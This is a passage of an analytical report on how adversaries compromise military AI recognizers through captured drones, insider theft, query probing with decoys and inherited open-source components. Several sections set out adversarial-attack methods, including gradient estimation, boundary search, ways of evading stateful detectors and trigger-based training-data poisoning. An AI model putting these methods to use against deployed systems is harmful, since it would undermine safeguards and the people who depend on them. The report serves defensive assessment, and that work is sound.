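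Iran recovered an American underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz in September 2026. *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on a Reuters report, identifies it as a 19-foot Dive-LD, made by the defense company Anduril, that malfunctioned during a survey. The US military and Anduril played down the loss, and the Navy called the vehicle defective and unclassified. Analysts thought the recovery was unlikely to give Iran a decisive advantage. One Iranian embassy promised an "unboxing ceremony" by the country's reverse engineers, but their findings, if any, aren't public. Even an unclassified vehicle's software could reveal how it navigates or what it fails to detect.

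The best-known recovery of a guided weapon allowed the Soviet Union to copy an American missile. In September 1958, Taiwanese fighters fired American Sidewinders at Chinese jets, in the first combat use of a heat-seeking air-to-air missile. At least one failed to explode. In the usual account, it stuck in a Chinese MiG-17, whose pilot flew home with it, though in other versions the Chinese found missiles on the ground. China eventually passed one to the Soviet Union, whose engineers copied it as the K-13. The copy entered service in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union supplied it to allies around the world. Gennady Sokolovsky, a senior Soviet missile engineer, later compared the Sidewinder to a university course in missile construction.

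Soviet industry had to learn to manufacture every part of the missile, but an enemy can copy a readable file of weights in minutes and use it on any suitable chip. As with the SIGABA cipher machine, the owner has to worry that an enemy will copy the system as well as attack it.

### Whether AI speeds up the work

Kuzyakin's remark about neural-network hacking algorithms is the only public claim that AI helped to open a captured weapon's software, and he didn't explain what the algorithms did. No one seems to have published a comparison of how long this work takes engineers with and without AI tools.

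There is better evidence about what an enemy can do with a working copy of the model. In 2025, AI agents that had the code broke more than a third of a set of real image defenses. Computerra's *LETI Algorithm Automatically Finds Vulnerabilities in Neural Networks for Autopilots* (2026) describes a related program from a university in St. Petersburg, Russia, that searches vision models for weaknesses and tests their resistance to attack. It is a testing tool for developers and has no known link to captured weapons, but the same kind of search would work on an enemy's model.

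AI agents are now good at reading unfamiliar software, so they very likely shorten this stage too. They help less with a burned memory chip or an encryption key lost when the battery came loose.

### What captors have done with the knowledge

No public case shows an armed force using recovered weights to craft an adversarial example. The known uses of recovered weapons are simpler. Ukraine publishes the names of parts from Russian weapons so that customs officers can stop shipments and diplomats can press other governments, according to an article on the Geran-3 drone by the defense news site Army Recognition. The date on a Jetson from a new Russian cruise missile showed that Nvidia's supply chain had produced it in March 2025, long after Western export restrictions began. Kuzyakin said he wanted to improve Russia's own autonomous drones. He was interested in the American developers' mistakes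 as well as their successes, according to Life.ru's *The Sleep of Reason* (2026).

This silence is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An army that had found a pattern the Hornet couldn't detect would want to keep it secret, because Ukraine could retrain the model. Also, drones with their own recognizers have been common for less than two years.

To counter the Hornet, Russian sources recommend jammers, interceptor drones and layered defenses around artillery, and they consider nets along the roads ineffective. They disagree about jamming. One report calls it the main defense, while Shumlianskyi describes it as mostly useless once the drone has locked onto a truck. These sources don't mention special paint or printed patterns, even though Russian forces have good reason to want a cheap way to hide a truck and have had many wrecks to study.

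## Espionage and insider theft of program data

A crashed drone carries only what it needs to fly and find targets. Its developers also have the training data, source code, test reports and plans for the next version, usually stored on office networks. An enemy can get these through a spy on the staff or by breaking into a contractor's computers.

### What a spy could take

The table lists the main items, starting with the one that would probably most help the enemy hide vehicles from the recognizer soon.

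| Item | What an enemy could do with it | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports | Put vehicles where the recognizer is known to miss them | Fixing the listed failures |
| Weights, with the code that prepares each image | Search for more failures and calculate patches | A sufficiently different model |
| Training data | Train a surrogate model, and see which vehicles and camouflage the data lack | New data, which take time to collect |
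| Other source code | Learn how many detections trigger an alert, and look for software flaws | A software update |
| Retraining plans | Judge how long the other items will stay useful | A change of schedule |

An enemy who wanted to build their own recognizer might put the training data first, because labeled military images are hard to collect.

A stolen test report may be more useful to an enemy than the model's weights because it already identifies the weaknesses that someone with the weights would have to find. Its results also come from the real camera flown over real vehicles, while an enemy with a stolen model has to test it on simulated images or their own photographs. Suppose a report shows that a recognizer finds 90 percent of trucks on open roads but only 30 percent of those parked under trees at dusk. An enemy who moves their trucks from open roads to the trees at dusk raises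 the share it misses from 10 to 70 percent, without any adversarial patches or AI engineers.

A spy could also memorize such a result. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which covers the know-how behind AI models, warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. That makes know-how harder to protect than model weights, which a developer can keep in one place.

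A test report covers only the failures that the developer knows about and may already be fixing. An enemy with the weights could find failures the developer has missed, and these might last longer.

Training data gave the attacker only a small advantage in RAND's 2022 experiment, but stealing it may still be worth a spy's effort in the long term because developers usually reuse it for the next model.

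Someone who can read a program's files may also be able to change them. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe an experiment in which altered training images taught a model to read a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. A model that recognizes vehicles could pass its ordinary tests with a hidden trigger like this, and the enemy would only have to paint a simple mark on each truck to have it misidentified. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, think cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than gradient attacks, assuming the attacker already has access to the computers.

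### Adolf Tolkachev

The best-documented theft of military test results took place in Moscow during the Cold War. According to *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a radar research institute, first approached the CIA in January 1977. The CIA suspected a trap and ignored him for more than a year. Starting in January 1979, he met its officers in person more than 20 times.

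Tolkachev supplied results from performance tests of new aircraft radars and from tests of how well fighter radars resisted jamming, as well as information on a fighter's target-recognition system. The US had sought the jamming results for years but could not get them by technical means such as satellites and radio intercepts. By December 1979, his information had led the US Air Force to reverse its plans for an electronics package on one of its newest fighters. In a 1980 memorandum, the CIA estimated that the information would keep its value for at least eight to ten years even if the Soviets discovered the spying, because they would need that long to design, test and deploy replacements.

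He signed documents out of the institute's library, took them home at lunchtime and photographed them with a camera clamped to the back of a chair. In December 1979 the institute began making employees leave their building passes at the library when they borrowed documents, so he could no longer take them home. It dropped the rule two months later, after women on the staff complained that they could no longer go shopping at lunch. In June 1980 he handed over almost 200 rolls of film.

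The library also kept a card listing everything he had borrowed, which would have made him an obvious suspect if the institute learned of a leak. The CIA forged a card with a less suspicious history, and he swapped it for the real one in March 1981.

In April 1983, security officers investigated a possible leak about the target-recognition system and asked for a list of everyone with access to information on it. Tolkachev had given the CIA material on the system a month earlier. He burned most of his spying equipment and carried a poison pill for days, but nobody arrested him. The institute's own controls slowed him down but didn't catch him. Royden has little doubt that Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had fired, betrayed Tolkachev in 1984 or 1985. Aldrich Ames, a serving CIA officer, also gave Tolkachev's name to the Soviets in 1985. The KGB, the Soviet security service, arrested Tolkachev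 that year, and the Soviet Union executed him in 1986.

### Theft from defense contractors

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation industry, helped two people in China steal data from American defense contractors between October 2008 and March 2014. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced* (2016) identifies his partners as Chinese military officers. One of them broke into company networks, including Boeing's, and emailed Su lists of the files. Su chose which ones to steal, translated some of them and helped write reports on their value for Chinese military intelligence.

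The charges concerned plans for the C-17 transport plane and the F-22 and F-35 fighters, according to SecurityWeek. The Washington Times (2016) reported the theft of hundreds of thousands of files. Canadian police arrested Su in July 2014, and he was later sentenced to 46 months. The Justice Department did not explain how investigators discovered the scheme, which lasted more than five years.

Su's main contribution was knowing which files to take. An intruder in an AI program's network would likewise have to find a few important test reports among thousands of routine files. AI agents can now do much of that sorting, so a thief may no longer need an industry expert.

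In January and February 2018, hackers working for the Chinese government stole 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for a US Navy research center on submarines and underwater weapons, The Washington Post reported that June. The data included plans for a new anti-ship missile, sensor data and a library on electronic warfare. All of it was on an unclassified network, although officials told the newspaper that the material could be considered classified when combined. A program developing military AI could make the same mistake if it treated each flight log or list of missed vehicles as routine, because together they would show where its recognizer fails.

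A Los Angeles-area company hired Chenguang Gong, an engineer, in January 2023 to manage the design of chips for infrared sensors. Between March 30 and April 26, he copied more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to personal storage devices, about half of them after accepting a job with a competitor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* (2025), the files included blueprints for sensors that detect missile launches from space and sensors that warn aircraft of heat-seeking missiles. An enemy could use such designs to work out what the sensors have trouble detecting.

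The FBI searched Gong's temporary home on May 8, less than two weeks after the company dismissed him. Agents also found hundreds of confidential or proprietary documents from a technology company where he had worked in 2014, according to the affidavit described in the US Department of Justice's *Engineer Arrested for Allegedly Stealing Trade Secret Technology* (2024). If he took them while he worked there, he had kept them for years, possibly without that company's knowledge. Gong had applied repeatedly to Chinese government programs that recruit foreign-based experts, but he pleaded guilty only to theft of trade secrets, a crime that doesn't require a foreign recipient.

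### Linwei Ding

The best-known AI case involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology.

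The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* (2026) credits Google with detecting and reporting the theft. The 2024 indictment suggests detection took a long time. Ding allegedly pasted the contents of files into a note-taking program on his work laptop and saved the notes as new documents, which helped him avoid notice. Google caught a later upload in December 2023 and then found the earlier ones, which had begun 19 months before.

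In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to a year in prison minus one day for the thefts (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October, while he was appealing his conviction, the US State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, 2026).

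Ding copied technical documents for about a year before anyone stopped him, even though his employer had excellent security engineers. This makes his case relevant to weapons programs, although he took no military system and, as far as the charges show, no model weights.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale of five security levels (SL) for protecting model weights, each defined by the strongest attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

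| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who make a moderate effort or pick targets by opportunity |
| SL3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Protecting a weapon's weights from theft by an enemy state would therefore require SL4 or SL5. Leading AI companies are at about SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article. The article also describes how unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but these users could at least have tried inputs on it.

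Security Level 5 (SL5) is still mostly a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is the first version of a detailed standard for data centers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach that level.

American defense contractors follow a separate scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which the Department of Defense began writing into contracts in November 2025. Its second level, for companies that hold sensitive unclassified information, has 110 security requirements. The certification and RAND's scale measure different things, so a contractor's certificate doesn't show which of RAND's attackers the contractor could stop.

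RAND also designed its scale with very large models in mind. A language model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a developer can make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves its servers. A small recognizer with five million weights takes up ten megabytes at the same precision, small enough to attach to an email. A limit on outgoing data would do little to protect it, and even less to protect a ten-page test report.

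### Thefts that nobody discovers

The public record includes only thefts that somebody discovered, so it gives a minimum for how often program data leak. The true number could be slightly higher or many times higher. A program office that has found no sign of a leak can't conclude that its secrets are safe. Tolkachev's institute had found no sign of one while he was photographing its documents, and neither had the US Navy during most of the years when the Walker ring was selling its cipher keys.

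The record may also make thieves look easier to catch than they are. Gong copied thousands of files in four weeks, and investigators came to his home soon afterward. An employee who reads one test report as part of their job and repeats the main results to a foreign contact leaves much less evidence and is less likely to appear in court.

Stolen data doesn't always reach an enemy. Su's reports went to the Chinese military, while the judge in Ding's case found no proof that he meant to help the Chinese government. Known thefts therefore outnumber the cases in which an enemy is known to have received the data.

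Secrecy has also worked for long periods. In 1980 the CIA wrote that it had previously learned this much about Soviet anti-aircraft missile systems only years after the Soviets had deployed them. Without a well-placed spy, even a rich and determined adversary usually had to wait for such information.

Stolen data can also be hard to use. The CIA's translators could not keep up with the material Tolkachev supplied, and officials estimated that the backlog in March 1980 would take eight clerks and three translators seven to eight weeks to clear. AI could now translate and sort the same material far faster. It would help less with designs that require a factory, such as the chips in Ding's files. The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026).

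Outdated information is a bigger problem for someone stealing AI data than it was for the CIA when it stole Soviet radar data. The Soviets needed most of a decade to replace a compromised radar, but a developer may be able to retrain a recognizer in days or weeks. An enemy who parks trucks according to last year's test report may be relying on a failure that the developer has since fixed, though a spy who still works there could report the fix.

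## Learning an enemy system's behavior by probing it

An enemy without a captured copy or a spy can still probe the real system by giving it different inputs and observing how it responds. Researchers have made this method very efficient against classifiers that respond immediately to every query. A weapon or surveillance system in the field may respond late, ambiguously or not at all, so many practitioners doubt that an enemy could attack one this way.

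### How a query attack works

A query is an input that an attacker gives the target to see its response. The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker can make. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) includes the query budget in the threat model, along with the attacker's knowledge and the kind of answer the target gives.

In a score-based attack, the attacker sees how confident the model is. Suppose a recognizer reports a tank with 92 percent confidence. The attacker changes a small square of the image and tries again. If the score falls to 90, the attacker keeps the change and moves on to another square. The attacker can also estimate the gradient without knowing the weights. If *J*(*x*) is the score for image *x*, *u* is a random pattern and μ is a small number, then

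(*J*(*x* + μ*u*) − *J*(*x*)) / μ

shows how fast the score changes when the attacker adds a little of the pattern. Combining the results for many patterns gives a rough version of the gradient that a white-box attacker would calculate.

In a decision-only attack, the attacker sees only whether the model detected the object. Most small changes to an image don't affect that answer, so the attacker starts with an image that already fools the model, perhaps because it is full of noise, and works back toward the original. Testing the image halfway between the two shows which half contains the boundary between detection and failure. Ten such tests, each halving the remaining range, locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images (1/2¹⁰). This search covers only one line, and an image can change in many thousands of directions. The attacker therefore tries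 small variations near the boundary to find a direction in which the boundary is closer to the original image, then repeats the process.

### How many queries an attack needs

Attacks that use a model's scores can succeed with dozens of queries, while attacks that use only its decisions need thousands, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026). The table shows results from four other papers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) and *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) give figures for the larger photographs of ImageNet. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on pictures of traffic signs.

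| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Scores | 63 on average | Eykholt and colleagues |
| RayS | Decision only | 328 (median) | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | Decision only | 1,752 or 3,591 (medians for two ways of limiting the change) | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| OPT | Decision only | 9,731 (median) | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Boundary Attack, the first of its kind | Decision only | More than 100,000 | Salmani and colleagues |
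| GRAPHITE, digital image | Decision only | 566 on average | Feng and colleagues |
| GRAPHITE, printable stickers | Decision only | 126,000 on average | Feng and colleagues |

The stickers are closest to what an enemy in the field would need. They must work from different angles and in different light, so GRAPHITE tests each candidate on many simulated views, which takes over 200 times as many queries as the digital version. In one physical test, printed stickers worked in 201 of 210 photographs.

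Attackers don't always succeed within a limited number of queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) made an ImageNet classifier mislabel 67.6 percent of images using 1,000 queries that returned only the classifier's decision. When the goal was one particular wrong label, the success rate was only 24.6 percent, even though the allowed changes were almost seven times as large. An enemy would therefore probably find it easier to hide a launcher than to make a dummy pass for a specific type of launcher. On CIFAR-10, robust training cut the success rate for producing a particular wrong label with 5,000 queries from 81.0 to 5.7 percent.

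An attacker may need far fewer queries when the target gives more detailed answers. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment in which copying a small image network took 1,000 queries when the target returned only labels, but 10 when it also returned gradients. Detailed outputs sometimes leak by accident. Eykholt and colleagues report that the email security company Proofpoint put its spam model's outputs in the headers of scanned emails. Outside researchers collected these outputs, trained a surrogate model on them and used it to evade the filter. A military recognizer's confidence scores could leak similarly if they appeared in reports that an enemy intercepted.

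*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for attacking object detectors with a patch. The method chooses the patch's position and pattern from the detector's scores and enlarges the patch only when the attack stops making progress. It worked well on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and somewhat less well on a transformer. An enemy under a surveillance drone would not normally see the scores the method needs.

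### Flights along Soviet borders

Armed forces probed one another's equipment long before anyone attacked a neural network. In the late 1940s, the US Navy and Air Force resumed flights to intercept foreign signals, some of them in planes nicknamed "ferrets", according to NSA's *Dedication and Sacrifice*. The Space Review describes how American planes regularly flew along the edges of the Soviet Union to record electronic emissions, mainly from radars. The Strategic Air Command needed to know where those radars were and what they could do because its bombers would have flown past them in a war.

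The crews could locate a radar and measure its frequency and pulse timing, as long as it was transmitting and within range. Before the first signals satellites, American knowledge of Soviet radars extended only about 200 miles from the coast, according to Citizendium's *Signals intelligence from 1954 to 1979*. A plane's presence could also provoke a reaction. On flights off North Korea, American listeners monitored how radars and air defenses reacted to the plane, according to *Lessons from Four North*.

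In the early 1960s the CIA was developing Oxcart, a spy plane designed to be hard to see on radar, so it needed to know how small a target an enemy radar's receiver could detect. The radar's signal did not reveal this. *Quality Elint* (Goldberg, 1968) reports that in 1962–63 the CIA expanded its precise measurements of radar signals to find out how vulnerable its reconnaissance craft were.

The CIA also ran a project called PALLADIUM, which recorded a Soviet radar's signal, altered it and sent it back, so that a ghost aircraft appeared on the operator's screen. The Americans could choose the ghost's apparent size and speed. In one operation off Cuba, a submarine also released balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes. The smallest sphere that the radar operators reported showed roughly how small an aircraft they could track.

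This was in effect a decision-only query attack. The CIA learned which ghosts the radar operators had noticed because American listeners were intercepting the operators' reports. Without those intercepts, it would have learned little about this, however many ghosts it put on the screen.

Probing with crewed aircraft was dangerous. Peterson, in *Maybe You Had to Be There*, an NSA history, covers 13 American reconnaissance planes that the Soviet Union shot down. Debenedetti and colleagues include this kind of penalty in their formula for the cost of an attack:

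cost = *Q*ₜ*c*₀ + *Q*ᵣ*c*ᵣ

Here *Q*ₜ is the total number of queries, *c*₀ is the basic cost of each, *Q*ᵣ is the number in which the target recognizes what the attacker wants to hide, and *c*ᵣ is the extra cost of being recognized. They found that half or more of the queries in existing attacks were recognized in this way. Salmani and colleagues estimate that someone testing forbidden images on a social network that allows ten violations would lose the account after about 20 posts. For a reconnaissance plane, *c*ᵣ could be the lives of the crew, but for an unmanned decoy it is little more than the price of the decoy, and armed forces can now build decoys by the thousand.

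### The Bekaa Valley

In the spring of 1981, Syria began moving Soviet-made SA-6 anti-aircraft missiles into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The SA-6 had shot down many Israeli planes in the 1973 war, when Israel had no effective way to jam its guidance radar. This time Israel had more than a year to study the batteries, and it photographed them repeatedly with small drones.

On June 9, 1982, Israel sent in decoy drones that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. Syrian air-defense crews turned on their radars and fired at the drones. Israel then attacked their batteries with bombs, artillery and missiles that home in on radar signals. By the usual count, it destroyed 17 of 19 batteries that day.

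Israel could observe where each active radar was, what frequency it used, and how its crew responded to an apparent raid. It could learn nothing this way about a radar that stayed off, and before the attack it could not tell whether Syria was holding back radar modes for wartime. It also did not find out exactly what a decoy had to look like for a Syrian crew to fire at it, but it only needed a reaction it could count on once.

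### Decoy drones over Ukraine and Poland

Since 2024 Russia has mixed cheap decoys into its drone attacks on Ukraine. The best known, the Gerbera, is a small drone made of foam and plywood. Some carry a reflector that makes them look larger on radar, and some have a camera and a mobile-network modem. Russia can often see roughly where a decoy's signal ended, and sometimes gets video from the flight. Ukraine's air force also publishes how many drones it shot down or jammed each night.

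Russia usually can't tell why a particular decoy survived or vanished. If it survived, the air defenses may have missed it, or recognized it as a decoy and saved their missiles. If it vanished, the cause could have been a missile, jamming or an engine failure.

On the night of September 9–10, 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Allied fighters, including Dutch F-35s, shot down up to four of them. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate. Russia denied that it had targeted Poland, and Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course.

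Whatever the intention, Russia could learn from the response. News reports named which aircraft types took off, which airports closed and where wreckage fell. They did not reveal how far away allied radars had first detected each drone, or whether the allies had failed to detect some drones or had chosen not to shoot at them.

### What hidden outcomes do to a search

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers who study attacks have neglected how hard it is to get feedback from a system that doesn't show outsiders its results. An attacker may learn that a company's scanner has found their malware only when the malware stops contacting them, and waiting for such signs takes time.

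Suppose an enemy wants to find a shape or flight pattern that makes an air defense system's software ignore its drones. If a decision-only attack needs 1,000 answers and the enemy launches 10 decoys a night, getting one answer from each, the attack would take 100 nights. These figures are hypothetical.

| What the enemy learns | Decoys needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome, immediately | 1,000 | 100 nights |
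| Every outcome, a week later | 1,000 | About 700 nights |
| One outcome in five | 5,000 | 500 nights |
| Every outcome, but one in five is misleading | 13,000 | 1,300 nights |
| One outcome in five, of which one in five is misleading | 65,000 | 6,500 nights, or about 18 years |

A delay matters because the enemy uses the results from each group of decoys to choose the next. It slows some attacks less than others. HopSkipJump uses over 90 percent of its queries to try random variations around a single point, and the enemy could test many of these with decoys on the same night. In a search that repeatedly halves a distance, the enemy has to wait for each result before choosing the next query.

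The outcome of a trial can mislead the enemy. A decoy that crashes from engine failure may look like one the defenders shot down, and one they deliberately ignored may look like one they missed. The enemy can repeat each trial and go by the most common result. If one outcome in five is wrong at random, it takes 13 repetitions to bring the chance of a wrong majority below 1 percent. A more efficient scheme would need fewer. But repetition doesn't help if the error is always the same, for example because the defenders never fire at lone drones.

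A larger decoy force shortens the search. Russia launched more than 5,000 long-range drones and decoys at Ukraine in some months of 2025, and at that rate 65,000 flights would take about 13 months. But most of those flights would be poor experiments, because the routes, weather and defending crews would vary. The defenders could also change their software several times in 13 months, which would force the enemy to repeat at least part of the search.

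On these assumptions, an enemy is very unlikely to reproduce a laboratory query attack on a fielded system. A program office could reasonably give that attack a low priority.

### How an enemy can manage with fewer answers

An enemy rarely needs to find a precise boundary. Suppose a drone can fly at any altitude up to 1,600 meters and the enemy wants to know how low it must fly to avoid detection. If there is a single cutoff, four clear answers locate it to within 100 meters. Attacks in the research literature take thousands of queries because they look for a change too small for a person to notice, but an enemy using a net or a new flight path doesn't need the change to be that small.

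The enemy can also try different tactics until one works. If each new idea has a 5 percent chance of success, the enemy has a better than even chance of finding one that works after 14 tries and a 95 percent chance after 59. If the enemy sends 10 decoys a night and can see the outcomes, 59 tries take six nights. The enemy would then have to repeat the successful tactic to make sure it hadn't worked by luck.

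The enemy can also learn from the defender's own attacks. When a truck is hit, the enemy learns that someone or something recognized it, and it also knows which trucks got through. It can compare loss rates without knowing why any single truck survived. Suppose drones hit 30 percent of ordinary trucks on a road but 15 percent of those with a new kind of net. After about 120 trips by each kind of truck, a standard statistical test has an 80 percent chance of showing that the nets help. A busy supply route could have that many trips in days. Russian analysts learned the Hornet's usual lock-on distance partly by watching its attacks.

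An enemy can use a surrogate model to narrow down which attacks to try before the first trial. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that surrogates make attacks that rely only on the target's decisions more efficient, though they help much less when they differ greatly from the target. An enemy could prepare 20 camouflage patterns using surrogates, then use real vehicles only to find out which of them works.

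An enemy that captures a copy of the system can query it as many times as it wants. If it runs the copy in simulation at 30 images per second, the 126,000 queries that GRAPHITE needs to design its stickers take 70 minutes.

The limited-feedback argument therefore applies mainly to systems the enemy has not captured, and to attacks that need many exact answers from the system. A program office that accepts the argument should still test its system against simple changes, such as nets or different flight paths and parking places, because an enemy can learn from a few strikes whether these work.

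### What it costs to limit feedback

A defender can turn off its radars when it doesn't need them, so that an enemy listening for their signals has nothing to record. The trade magazine Electronics (1964) reported that American forces tended to leave everything on, so a Soviet plane could learn a lot from 100 miles offshore. But a radar that is off detects nothing. Syrian crews in the Bekaa Valley could have hidden their positions by keeping their radars off, but they would have let the apparent raid through. A camera emits no signal, so an enemy who wants to learn about a camera-based recognizer has to watch how its owner responds.

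The owner can delay that response. If artillery waits several hours and hits a launcher at its next hiding place, the enemy won't know which drone found it, or where. But the launcher may fire in the meantime. An air defense crew usually has only minutes and can't wait.

Varying the response has greater drawbacks. Dashtbani and colleagues tested a defense that randomly rescales a classifier's scores without changing its decisions. It greatly reduced the success of attacks that use the scores, but they acknowledge that it doesn't work against attacks that use only the decisions. To mislead an enemy who sees only decisions, a defender has to change some of them, for instance by letting targets go. The variation also has to be random. Dashtbani and colleagues attacked an older defense that distorts scores in a regular pattern, and reversing the direction of the search whenever it got stuck raised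 their success rate by more than 35 percent.

Suppose air defenses randomly spare one in five of the drones they recognize. An enemy who sees a decoy shot down still knows that the defenses recognized it, and a decoy they always recognize has only a 0.8 percent chance (0.2³) of surviving three flights in a row. The enemy can therefore almost always learn whether the defenses recognize a decoy design by flying it up to three times, while the defenders give up a fifth of their shots at real attackers. Sparing drones at random probably makes sense only when those drones can do little damage.

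A defender can also look for signs of probing in its own records. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for series that resemble an attack in progress. They also described a way around such defenses. A later detector, Blacklight, raises an alarm when a new image closely resembles an earlier one. Eykholt and colleagues gave it a memory of 50 images, and it stopped 76 of 100 Square attacks on an ordinary classifier. Nearly every attack succeeded when the attacker inserted more than 35 unrelated images between rounds. The attack by Liu and colleagues evaded Blacklight completely.

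False alarms could be a bigger problem in military use than in these tests. Blacklight raised none on more than 130,000 ordinary photographs and voice commands. But Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) warn in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* that similar harmless images, such as stills from a security camera, can set off such detectors. A drone circling over a road produces thousands of similar images. Lee and colleagues' detector also checks whether the model's scores change as they would if someone were choosing each image in response to the last. It caught every attack in their tests and raised false alarms in at most 6 percent of harmless cases, compared with 42 percent for another detector. Even at 6 percent, 200 drones that each recorded one harmless sequence a day would produce 12 false alarms daily.

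An armed force would have to collect its units' records in one place to notice an enemy who probes several of them in turn. Sending the records uses radio links that may be scarce in combat, and storing them together gives spies another valuable file to steal. A website can close a suspicious account, but an armed force that detects probing can't stop the enemy from sending another decoy. It can change its tactics or retrain its recognizer, though that work would be wasted if the alarm were false.

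## Commercial and open-source parts the enemy can also obtain

Developers of military vision systems rarely build every part themselves. An enemy who has never captured, stolen or probed a particular drone can often buy the same computer and download the same software.

### Which parts are public

The computer is usually the easiest part to identify. Nvidia sells its Jetson modules to hobbyists as well as companies, and Ukrainian investigators found them in the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. In the V2U, the module sits inside a Leetop A203, a small Chinese computer, according to Hubina. The module costs $249, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI-enabled “Klin” drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules* reports that the Klin, another Russian drone, uses an older Jetson TX2 to pick out targets. Calibre Defence,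 a defense news site, lists Western companies among the buyers of Jetson modules, including Germany's Helsing and America's Skydio, and the US Army has bought Skydio drones for short-range reconnaissance.

The autopilot keeps the drone stable and on course while the Jetson processes the images. Builders usually run ArduPilot or PX4, both open-source, on a separate flight controller, according to the ArduPilot forum post *We Merged a Jetson Carrier Board and an ArduPilot Flight Controller*. The Klin has a Cube Orange, an Australian board that normally runs one of these autopilots. Ukraine used ArduPilot in its June 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, the technology site 404 Media reported. An enemy can read the source code to learn how such a drone reacts when it loses its satellite signal, though the owner may have changed the settings.

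Camera parts are also on sale. The V2U has a Sony image sensor, according to DroneXL (2025). In the fall of 2026, a Russian Geran-5 K5-K jet-powered attack drone landed almost intact in a Ukrainian field. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found 93 foreign electronic components in it and published a 3D model of it. The drone navigates by comparing stored pictures of the ground with images from a dual-band camera, which records two ranges of wavelengths. The latest Geran-4 has the same avionics, so anyone who studies one drone also learns about the other.

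Published teardowns seldom name the detector, so the evidence about detectors is less direct. Most detectors are first trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, according to *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026). The company Ultralytics distributes YOLO detectors with trained weights. In 2018 Google said it was supplying TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, to Project Maven, the US program for finding objects in drone video.

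Smith and Ingram write that most organizations rely on public or commercial datasets because collecting and labeling images is expensive. In 2018, two US agencies released one such dataset, xView, a set of satellite images with about a million labeled objects, including trucks, ships and aircraft.

### How a model inherits weaknesses

A developer with few labeled military images usually downloads a network that someone else trained on millions of ordinary pictures, then continues training it on the military ones. Engineers call this second stage fine-tuning. The downloaded part, or encoder, turns an image *x* into a list of numbers, *b*(*x*). A small new part, the head *h*, turns that list into a label. The whole model is

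*f*(*x*) = *h*(*b*(*x*))

The head, *h*, uses only the output of the encoder, *b*. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a truck until the encoder's output for the altered picture, *x′*, matches its output for a picture of an empty field, *t*. Then *b*(*x′*) = *b*(*t*), so *h*(*b*(*x′*)) = *h*(*b*(*t*)), and the model gives both pictures the same label. The attacker needs the encoder, which is public, but not the head or the images used to train it. In practice the two outputs are only close, and if the developer also retrains the encoder, the public copy becomes a less accurate guide to the one in use.

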